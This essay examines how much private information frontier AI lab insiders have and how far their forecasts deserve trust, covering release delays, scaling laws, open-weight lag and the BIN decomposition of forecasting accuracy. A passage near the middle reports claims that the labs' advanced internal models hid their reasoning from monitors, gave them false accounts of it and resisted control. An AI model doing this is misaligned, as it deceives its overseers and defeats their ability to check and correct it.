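# Private Information and Forecasting Skill: How Much Do Frontier AI Lab Insiders Know, and How Far Should Outsiders Trust Their Forecasts?

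## What do lab insiders know that outsiders do not?

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are among the most capable. People who work there see unreleased models, experimental results and company plans that the public does not. Some of them make public forecasts about AI, and listeners often give those forecasts extra weight because they assume the forecaster has private information. Whether the forecasts deserve that extra weight depends partly on what the forecasters have seen and partly on how well they reason from it.

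GPT-4 shows how lab insiders can have evidence that outsiders lack. The model finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, but the public first used it in March 2023. Suppose that in October 2022 someone had asked whether any lab would publish a score of at least 80% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, by the end of March. The best published score was around 75%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a score of 86.4% for GPT-4's base model, the version that had been trained to predict text but not yet tuned for use as a product. Anyone at OpenAI with access to the model could therefore have measured something close to that score in the autumn of 2022. Careful reasoning alone would not have told an outsider that the model existed.

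### Three kinds of private information

Private information means facts that are relevant to a forecast and known to the forecaster but not to the public. At an AI lab, most of it concerns unreleased models, internal training results or company plans.

Access to unreleased models helps insiders answer questions about what AI can do now, because they can test what outsiders have to predict. At the start of November 2026, for example, outsiders had only released models to help them judge whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers) by the end of the year. The proof came out that month. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the Anthropic mathematician who presented it had used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model. Mills's sources described unreleased models at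 both Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones. A chart of Anthropic's models includes internal ones from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Insiders' private information can also be discouraging. In December 2024 OpenAI published impressive test results for a new reasoning system. Two people involved in the work told Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati of The Information that most of the gains vanished when OpenAI's researchers turned the system into a chat product called o3. Anyone who knew about this loss had reason to expect less of the product than the public did.

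Internal training results bear on how fast AI will improve. Labs track a quantity called pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss with the formula

$L(C) = aC^b + c$

Here $C$ is the computing power used in training, $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes, and $a$ and $b$ (which is negative) determine how quickly the rest shrinks. OpenAI estimated these constants from small models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made its prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval, and registered those predictions before training ended. They were close for most of the problems, but GPT-4 did worse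 than predicted on the easiest group, and OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems. So for several months some employees had a decent quantitative forecast of a model that was not yet finished.

Some of this material has since become public. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledging that they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that labs rarely share such data. Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks such as coding, so someone with both curves still lacks part of what determines the next product. Outsiders may be wrong about other inputs too. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic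 co-founder, wrote in early December that people tend to overestimate the computing power behind the company's models, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations each to train, as 机器之心 also reported.

Knowing a company's plans helps insiders forecast what it will release and when. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced the result in a post, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, and said the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. If asked whether the public would be able to use such a model by September, an insider who knew only about the result would have leaned towards yes, but learning of the plan would have made them lean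 towards no.

Plans are weaker evidence than measurements because companies change them. Mills found staff at Anthropic and OpenAI debating whether to release future frontier models, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. The more often labs hold models back, the more forecasts about publicly available AI depend on these decisions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reason they gave was that a company would not want to speed up its competitors.

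### Scoring a forecast

To compare an insider's forecasts with an outsider's, we need probabilities from both and a rule for scoring them, usually the Brier score. For one yes-or-no question, the score is $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better.

A single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had said 95% on the MMLU question and an outsider had said 30%. OpenAI published its 86.4% in time, so $y = 1$. The engineer scores $(0.95 - 1)^2 = 0.0025$ and the outsider scores $(0.30 - 1)^2 = 0.49$. (Saying 50% to everything always scores 0.25.) But if OpenAI had held its report back until April, and no other lab had reached 80%, the engineer would have scored 0.9025 and the outsider 0.09, even though GPT-4 would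 have been just as good.

Squaring the error rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so has an expected score of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule strictly proper if, like this one, it gives the best expected score only to forecasters who report their true belief.

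Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, events they give a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. A calibrated forecaster can still be poorly informed. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which days will be wet. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date that settles it. For the MMLU question, the horizon was about six months.

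### Access, expertise and skill

An insider might forecast well because of private information, domain expertise, or forecasting skill. Domain expertise is an understanding of how AI systems work and how people build them, which a person keeps after losing access to a lab. Forecasting skill is the ability to turn given information into accurate probabilities.

OpenAI's loss formula helps to show the difference between private information and forecasting skill. Its general form came from published research, so an expert anywhere could have known it. But OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and computing power out of the technical report, so an outside expert without private information of that kind had no numbers to put into the formula. Even with all the numbers filled in, the formula predicts only the model's loss. Estimating the probability that the model will pass a bar exam, or that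 the company will release it by March, also takes judgment, and some people have better judgment than others.

Four imagined forecasters have these things in different proportions.

| Forecaster | Private information | Domain expertise | Forecasting skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab engineer with poor calibration | Current | High | Low |
| Superforecaster with no access | None | Modest | High |
| Former lab employee | Out of date | High | Unknown |
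| Connected outsider | Partial, second-hand | High | Unknown |

A superforecaster is a generalist whom tournament organisers have selected for an excellent record. Suppose that the engineer and the superforecaster both answer ten questions about whether projects at the engineer's lab will finish on time, and that six do. The engineer, who knows the projects, gives 98% to seven of them, of which five finish on time, and 2% to the other three, of which one does. These forecasts are on the right side of 50% for seven of the ten questions, but their average Brier score is 0.288. The superforecaster knows only that about six in ten such projects finish on time, says 60% to every question, and scores a better 0.24. The engineer's information was still real, and the engineer would have beaten the superforecaster with a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 30% instead of 98% and 2%.

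The former employee still understands how a lab trains its models but has to wait for news of the latest ones. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thanking the company for releasing its loss figures in November 2026. The connected outsider is a researcher or journalist who talks to insiders often and hears rumours before the public does. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is one by his own account. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders explain that Buck's contacts at the labs mostly tell him things their employers would approve of, and that other researchers occasionally let slip what seem to be important secrets.

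Real forecasters are harder to sort. Wei, who announced the olympiad result, forecast in 2021, as a doctoral student, that AI would reach 30% on a mathematics benchmark called MATH by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. By that date models had saturated the benchmark, according to an OpenAI researcher's post quoted in Willison (2025). One bad miss does not show that Wei is a bad forecaster, but it does suggest that knowing the field does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Differences between groups are ambiguous too. The academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than the lab researchers were. The lab researchers may have seen something the academics had not, or people who already expect fast progress may be more likely to join a lab. The sample was also small and partly self-selected, since only 25 of the 182 people invited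 took part. Telling these explanations apart takes many scored forecasts and a method such as the BIN model, which splits differences in accuracy into bias, information and noise.

### Degrees of access

Insiders, meaning people with current access to a lab's non-public information, differ widely in how much they know. Labs deliberately restrict information internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that compartmentalization was the best way to protect secrets, because a company of a thousand people in which everyone knows everything is sure to contain a leaker and a spy. OpenAI's version is known as "information tenting". While the company was developing its reasoning model o1, only staff with clearance could discuss the project, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Maginative's *Inside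 OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person who told the newspaper, "You either had everything or nothing," and adds that OpenAI later refined the policy.

Small teams can also limit what most lab employees know. Three people at OpenAI started the olympiad project only a few months before the contest, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. The post that Willison quotes says that lab staff usually know where the frontier is months before anyone else, but that this result surprised "even … many researchers at OpenAI". In June 2025, most of the company's employees may have known little more about AI's prospects in olympiad mathematics than a well-read outsider did.

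What insiders know also depends on their rank. A chief executive can see across the lab's compartments and helps set release plans, whereas an engineer may know one training run in detail and hear about the rest secondhand. Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive. Their guess implies that a good deal remains hidden from most staff.

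Some people outside the companies have partial access. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to test GPT-4, and more than 50 worked with early versions of the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that regulators receive certain non-public reports about internal AI use under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, but finds that policymakers still see too little to judge the risks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends widening access by requiring companies to share selected information with key outside parties.

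Insiders at one lab are still outsiders to the others. To Buck and Anders, employees of American companies seemed as surprised as most people by the quality of DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model. Buck and Anders have also heard that OpenAI kept quiet about the training method behind o1 while wrongly assuming that its rivals already knew of it. Rumours do travel between companies, and Buck often hears about one lab from friends at another. An outsider with friends at several labs could therefore be better informed about the whole industry than an engineer who knows only one lab.

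## How far ahead of the public are insiders?

An insider's information lead is how many months earlier they learn something than a given outsider. In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris and Anders estimated this lead relative to Buck himself. He compared joining a frontier lab and learning what its employees learn with having a crystal ball that tells him everything he would otherwise know $n$ months from now. His median guess was that the two would be equally useful to him if $n$ were 2.5. The lab employees he asked gave similar answers, but he has not done a proper survey and is not very sure of the figure.

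The ball would cover every company and show events that nobody has foreseen, such as a surprise release by a Chinese lab, while the job would cover one company in much more depth, including matters that never become public. The 2.5 months therefore compares the overall value of the two, and is not the delay on any particular fact. Suppose that three labs matter equally, and that an employee of one is seven months ahead of Buck on that lab but no better informed about the other two. If the value of information grew in proportion to the months, the job would be worth as much as a ball that shows 7/3, or about 2.3, months ahead. An insider could therefore be many months ahead on one model even if the overall estimate is small.

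Buck was also measuring how useful the information is for making AI go well, which is different from how much it improves forecasts. He puts most weight on what employees know about safety: how companies train models to behave, what goes wrong, and how people inside respond. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's values and personality, and outsiders know very little about how frontier labs do it. Such information has moderately changed some of his acquaintances' views on the risk of misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend), while other employees say it made little difference.

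Knowing how a lab trains character would hardly help anyone forecast a benchmark score. It would help a lot to know what an unreleased model can do, but Buck ranks that knowledge second for his purposes. In May he also thought labs were releasing models too quickly for employees to be far ahead of the public on it. If he had asked about forecasting accuracy instead, the answer could have been smaller or larger than 2.5 months.

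Most people are further behind than a connected outsider like Buck, though nobody has measured by how much. Someone who follows AI news closely but has no contacts has to wait for rumours to reach print. If that takes a month or two, which is a guess, they are about four months behind insiders. People who notice only what their own AI products can do are further behind still. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026), written for investors, estimates that the public waits perhaps a year or two for the models insiders use, but gives no evidence.

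Parekh has better evidence that insiders can use more computing power than the public. One research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes) in about 36 hours. Parekh calculates that this is about ten times what the consumer plan with the highest limit, at $200 a month, would allow in the same time. Insiders may therefore see a model do things that subscribers could not get it to do even after its release.

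### How long labs have held models back

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. Field and colleagues note that the company reported spending six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes. The version insiders had in August was therefore not quite the one the public got.

The next big delay concerned o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, which came out in September 2024. Buck counts ten months of secrecy, because a project called Q* existed by November 2023 at the latest. This count starts at an earlier stage of development than the one for GPT-4, which was already trained in August 2022. Counting from when o1 finished training might give a much shorter delay. The secrecy was also incomplete, because newspapers printed the name Q* in November 2023. Attentive outsiders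 therefore knew that OpenAI was working on something, but not how well it worked.

By 2026 outsiders were getting results sooner. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, staff could use an early version of the model from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure it would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic published the card, with extensive test results, six weeks later, on 7 April. That gap is a little longer than the one month Buck gives.

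Outsiders could now read about the model, but few could use it. Anthropic had found that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and gave it only to a few partners for defensive work. In June the company released a newer model in two forms. According to Anthropic's system card for that model, Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted but goes only to trusted partners. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July after an interruption. The public waited six weeks for the results and about four months for lasting access to a related model, with some of its abilities blocked.

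| Model | Known inside the lab by | Results public | Open to general users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | March 2023, about 7 months later | March 2023 |
| o1 | November 2023 (Q* project) | September 2024, about 10 months later | September 2024 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (internal use) | 7 April 2026, 6 weeks later | Partners only; Fable 5 followed in June |

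For forecasting, how long outsiders wait to see a model's test results matters more than how long they wait to use it. Someone who read the Mythos card in April had a fair idea of what the best models could do without ever using one. But published tests leave out some of what staff learn from daily use. Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on trends in past performance and on its own users' impressions, which outsiders saw only in excerpts.

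These cases are a poor guide to the usual delay, because Buck picked the first two as big examples of what insiders knew early. Most models were probably kept private for less time.

### Scaling laws as private knowledge

Labs can also know more than the public about how to build models. Buck's example is the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources used to train it. DeepMind's showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A smaller model trained on more text would perform better for the same computing power. Buck reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew this before DeepMind published it, but he doesn't say how long before.

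An insider in 2021 knew that labs could improve their models without buying more chips, by dividing computing power differently between model size and training text, and so had reason to expect faster progress. An outsider could estimate how much computing power the next models would use, but would naturally have assumed that labs would keep dividing it as before.

A scaling law also lets a lab predict how a particular model will turn out. For GPT-4, OpenAI used the formula $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is computing power, and $c$ is the part of the loss that never goes away. As an invented example, suppose that $c$ is 1.0 and that, in small training runs, the rest of the loss falls by 37% whenever computing power grows by a factor of 100. If a model trained with a ten-thousandth of the planned computing power has a loss of 2.0, the part that can still shrink is 1.0. The full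 run increases computing power by a factor of 100 twice, which shrinks that part to 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.40, so the lab predicts a loss of about 1.40.

The lab can make this calculation before it pays for the big run. It can also predict the loss of the model after that by putting a larger $C$ into the same formula. An employee who knows the constants and how much computing power the company has ordered can therefore forecast loss beyond the next release, if the trend holds.

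Loss matters to most forecasters only if it tells them what a model will be able to do. For programming problems, OpenAI found a second regularity:

$-E_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. The left side averages its negative logarithm over a set of problems, $P$. It is zero if the model always succeeds and grows as successes become rarer. It would be 0.69 if every problem had a pass rate of 50%, and 2.3 if every problem had a pass rate of 10%. Since $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive, the left side shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. OpenAI fitted this curve to models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

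The method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate from. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model in it had solved at least once. This is a serious limitation for forecasters, who often want to know about things that no model can do yet. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models had done worse as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have given the wrong answer.

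OpenAI's staff were ahead of the public on loss by more than the seven-month release delay, but their lead was much smaller on abilities that had not yet appeared in smaller models.

Technical secrets can also be reasons to expect less progress. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before he did that simply doing more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in ability. Outsiders who did not know this could easily have expected too much from the next few models.

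### What open-weight models suggest about technical secrets

Buck doubts that labs have many important technical secrets left. One of his reasons is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the labs' closed ones, even though the developers of open-weight models have less computing power and worse data. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the average was three months.

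They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when they required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

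Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored about 153.5. Kimi was therefore at least five months behind at release by the stricter test.

Open-weight developers like Moonshot stay within several months of the closed labs, even though they use less computing power and mostly lack the labs' secret methods. This short lag limits how much of an advantage those methods can provide. It would be hard to explain if they put the closed labs two years ahead.

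But the limit is loose. Open-weight developers often train their models on the output of closed ones, a practice called distillation, which lets them copy an ability without discovering the method that produced it. Buck therefore thinks they are further behind in methods than in scores. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Four months may also be an underestimate, because the average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

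More importantly, the index includes only models with enough public results, so it leaves out whatever the labs have not released. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model, R1, about four months after o1 came out, but by then OpenAI's staff had known about the approach for more than a year. An outsider who had learned of it when they did could have forecast that reasoning models would arrive across the industry, even though the method gave OpenAI only a brief advantage over its rivals.

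### What insiders failed to foresee

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its success seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it, as Buck recalls. They had private information about GPT-4, a much stronger model that had finished training three months earlier. But knowing what a model could do did not let them predict how millions of people would react to a chatbot. Buck, who had talked to such chatbots before, was also surprised.

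Insiders can be wrong about their own lab's next result as well as about models built elsewhere, such as DeepSeek's V3, which surprised employees of American labs. According to Mills, breakthroughs at Anthropic and OpenAI shocked researchers in the autumn of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had already improved on earlier models by more than Anthropic's past trend would have suggested, and late in testing the company found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. Employees who are among the first to see a result may have been no better than outsiders at predicting it a few months earlier. This is one reason to expect their head start to help less with forecasts further into the future.

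### Is the lead growing?

Until the spring of 2026, insiders' lead on new models seemed to be shrinking, from seven months for GPT-4 to six weeks for the results of Mythos Preview. Buck attributes this to competition. In 2022 OpenAI could hold back the best model in the world without losing customers, and he doubts that it could do so now. Ten of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned financial pressure as a reason for labs to release even models that can speed up AI research. One of them, a start-up founder, pointed out that labs have to keep raising enormous sums and that investors want revenue to grow.

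Buck expected the trend to reverse if AI began to speed up research at one company. A lab that was confident of staying ahead could use its best model to build the next one and would feel less pressure to sell it. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that releasing a model slows work on the next one. Before a release, a lab has to build safeguards and interfaces, make secure arrangements with cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for ordinary uses, such as making slides, that do nothing for AI research. Patel adds that labs may fear a public or government backlash if each release threatens more jobs.

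A lab also has to divide its chips between serving customers and running its own research, as ten of Field and colleagues' interviewees noted. A former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries.

How far insiders are ahead of the public depends heavily on whether one lab gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about the others. It's not clear that any lab had such a lead in late 2026, when both Anthropic and OpenAI had strong unreleased models. If competition were the only factor, both would have good reason to release them.

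Safety concerns now give OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to delay releases that has little to do with who is ahead. On 24 November, Mills reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely to the public. The sources said that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

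This is good evidence that internal models were well ahead of public ones in November, but weaker evidence of how long the lead was, because the sources are anonymous and Mills does not report when the models finished training. The fears may also ease. In April, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, but by June it had put strong enough safeguards on a newer model to sell it to the public.

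Outsiders can measure release delays only for models that labs have already released, so their estimates may be too low. If a lab trains three models, releases two after six weeks and holds the third for a year, anyone who averages the delays before the third is released will get six weeks, but the true average is about 21 weeks. If labs have begun to hold their strongest models for longer, outsiders won't see the change in the data until the labs release those models.

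If AI progress speeds up, the same delay leaves the public further behind. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Epoch's scores give a rough idea of the possible effect. OpenAI's models gained a little under one point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a 2.5-month lead amounted to about 2.4 points. If the pace doubled, the same lead would amount to nearly 5 points.

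Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The postponement was useful private information for anyone forecasting Anthropic's next release until 30 November, when Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) revealed a training delay, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported. The essay also proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. Under this plan, as Patel describes it, a lab would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, according to Parekh.

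A waiting period of this kind would slow the growth of the gap in ability, but a lab could still keep its models private indefinitely. Patel therefore proposes requiring a lab to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. The lab could take its time over safety testing, but each month it kept the model private would delay its next one.

The public's knowledge of the best models may fall behind more slowly than its access to them. The Riemann proof gave outsiders strong evidence about a model they could not use, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves that they used to keep private. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, whose access is similar to an employee's. Outsiders may therefore hear within weeks what the best internal models can do, but wait much longer to use them. Buck's estimate of 2.5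 months dates from May, before most of these developments. It may still be about right for someone with his contacts, but insiders probably now see more progress in that time than they did in May.

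## How can better information be told apart from better judgment?

If a lab's employees forecast AI progress more accurately than outsiders, their Brier scores alone do not show whether the reason is private information or better judgment. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the BIN model to explain why one group of forecasters scores better than another.

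### A coin game

A game can illustrate the model's three terms. In each round, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability that both tosses land heads. A forecaster who knows only that the coin is fair should say 25% every time.

Now suppose a forecaster learns the result of the first toss. After tails, two heads are impossible, so the forecaster says 0%. After heads, the forecaster says 50%. The average forecast is still 25%, but the forecasts now vary with the outcome. Satopää and colleagues call this kind of variation "information".

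Another forecaster also sees the first toss but wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. This forecaster says 0% or 60%, and these forecasts are biased because their average, 30%, is too high. A third forecaster hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first of the two. The forecasts are again 0% or 50%, and their average is correct, but the variation between them is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

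| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss, thinks the coin favours heads | 0% or 60% | 30% | 0.13 |
| Misled by an unrelated toss | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.25 |

The misled forecaster does worse than someone who has seen nothing, and having some real information does not prevent this. Suppose a forecaster hears the results of the real first toss and an unrelated one, and believes these are the two that count. The forecaster says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise, and scores 0.25, twice as bad as someone who saw only the real toss. A lab employee could be in a similar position after seeing a new model's test results and hearing colleagues' excitement about it, if the excitement is unrelated to how good the model is.

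### The hidden variable

For real events, the model replaces the tosses with a hidden quantity, $Z^*$, which adds up all the evidence for and against an event, including evidence that nobody can have yet. The event happens if $Z^*$ is above zero. Across questions, $Z^*$ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1 and a mean that depends on how often such events happen. If one in five happens, the mean is about −0.84, because a bell curve centred there has a fifth of its area above zero.

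A forecaster cannot see $Z^*$ but has a reading of it, $Z_0$, which depends on the evidence they have found and how they interpret it. The three terms are then

$\text{bias} = E[Z_0] - E[Z^*]$

$\text{information} = \mathrm{Cov}(Z_0, Z^*)$

$\text{noise} = \mathrm{Var}(Z_0) - \mathrm{Cov}(Z_0, Z^*)$

Bias is the difference between the mean reading and the mean of the truth, so it is positive when the readings are too high on average. Information is the covariance between the readings and the truth, or how much they move together. It runs from 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing beyond the base rate to 1 for one who knows everything. Noise is the variance in the readings that is unrelated to the truth.

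The forecaster turns the reading into a probability:

$p = \Phi\left(\dfrac{Z_0}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right)$

Here $\gamma$ is the forecaster's information and $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $x$. If $\gamma$ is 0.6, a reading of −0.5 becomes a forecast of $\Phi(-0.79)$, or about 21%. Better-informed forecasters divide by a smaller number, so the same reading produces a more confident forecast.

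This formula assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Forecasters who knew their readings were noisy would hedge, so their forecasts would look just like those of people with less information and no noise. A cautious insider who distrusts office rumours could therefore seem less well informed than they are.

Nobody can tell bias from noise in a single forecast, so the model needs two groups' forecasts on many questions to estimate one level of bias, information and noise for each group. It then calculates how much each of the three contributes to the difference in Brier scores. These contributions depend on the order in which the three are changed. In an extreme example from Satopää and colleagues, one group has no information and unlimited noise, so it says 0% or 100% at random and scores 0.5. Giving this group perfect information first does nothing, because unlimited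 noise still makes its forecasts random. Removing the noise first improves the score to 0.25, and perfect information then improves it to 0. The model averages over all possible orders, which here attributes 0.125 of the improvement to information and 0.375 to noise.

Access to a lab helps a careful forecaster more than an erratic one. There may be no single way to divide an insider's advantage between information and judgment, because the value of each depends on the other.

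### What made superforecasters better

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to data from the Good Judgment Project, a team that recruited thousands of forecasters. The team competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. One question asked whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Each year the project gave the title "superforecaster" to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters and had them work together the following year.

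Across 140 questions, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.08 thirty days before the questions closed, compared with 0.19 for individuals without training.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Reduction in the untrained group's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |

The percentages are shares of the model's predicted score for untrained individuals. The predicted score is somewhat higher than their actual score of 0.19, so the percentages do not add up to the actual improvement. Of the improvement that the model accounts for, half came from lower noise, about a third from lower bias and about a sixth from better information. The estimated probability that superforecasters were less biased is 90%, compared with close to 100% for both lower noise and better information.

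The project selected superforecasters, trained them and put them in teams, so they differed from the untrained individuals in several ways. The effect of training is easier to interpret because the project assigned other people to it at random. A tutorial on probabilistic reasoning improved individuals' scores from 0.21 to 0.19, almost entirely by reducing noise. Their information did not change, so people can evidently become better forecasters without learning anything new about the world.

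Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before the questions closed and found that noise mattered throughout. At 60 days, superforecasters had less noise and less bias than ordinary trained teams, but not much more information. Their advantage in information grew as the closing date approached and more news came out. About ten days before closing, they were briefly more biased than the ordinary teams, perhaps because they pushed their forecasts towards 0% to win the tournament.

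Sixty days is less than Buck's 2.5-month estimate of insiders' overall lead over him. Forecasters in the tournament learned more as events unfolded in public. There is no reason to expect the same pattern for lab employees, who may already have the decisive fact 60 days before a question closes, as OpenAI's staff did with GPT-4's test scores.

### Why these results may not carry over to labs

IARPA wanted to measure general forecasting ability with as little influence from specialised knowledge as possible, so it chose questions on subjects as different as Ebola, Arctic sea ice and the difference between German and Spanish bond yields. Hardly anyone could have had private information about more than a few of them. By contrast, many questions about AI depend on something that a few hundred people at the labs already know. The 8.1% for information may therefore greatly understate how much access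 to a lab improves forecasts.

Access can also reduce noise. An outsider trying to guess an unreleased model's test score has to interpret rumours, job adverts and vague posts by employees, many of which mean nothing. An insider who has seen the score can ignore them. In the BIN model, part of the insider's advantage would appear as lower noise, which someone reading the results might mistake for better judgment.

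The opposite mistake is also possible, because the information term does not separate having a private fact from noticing a public one. Superforecasters' information was almost twice that of untrained individuals, although both groups relied on public sources. The superforecasters must have found more of the relevant evidence, shared it with their teammates or understood better what it meant. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) had made a similar point with an experiment in which 416 students guessed the weights of 20 people from photographs. Every student saw the same photographs, but some may have looked at the face and others at the build, so their guesses could contain different information.

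AI forecasters provide a cleaner test, because researchers control what they see. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model on about 7,000 questions drawn from the news. The copies saw the same articles and differed only in the scoring rule used to reward them. When the team applied the BIN model to their forecasts on 965 new questions, the copies differed in information as well as in bias and noise, even though none had access to anything the others lacked.

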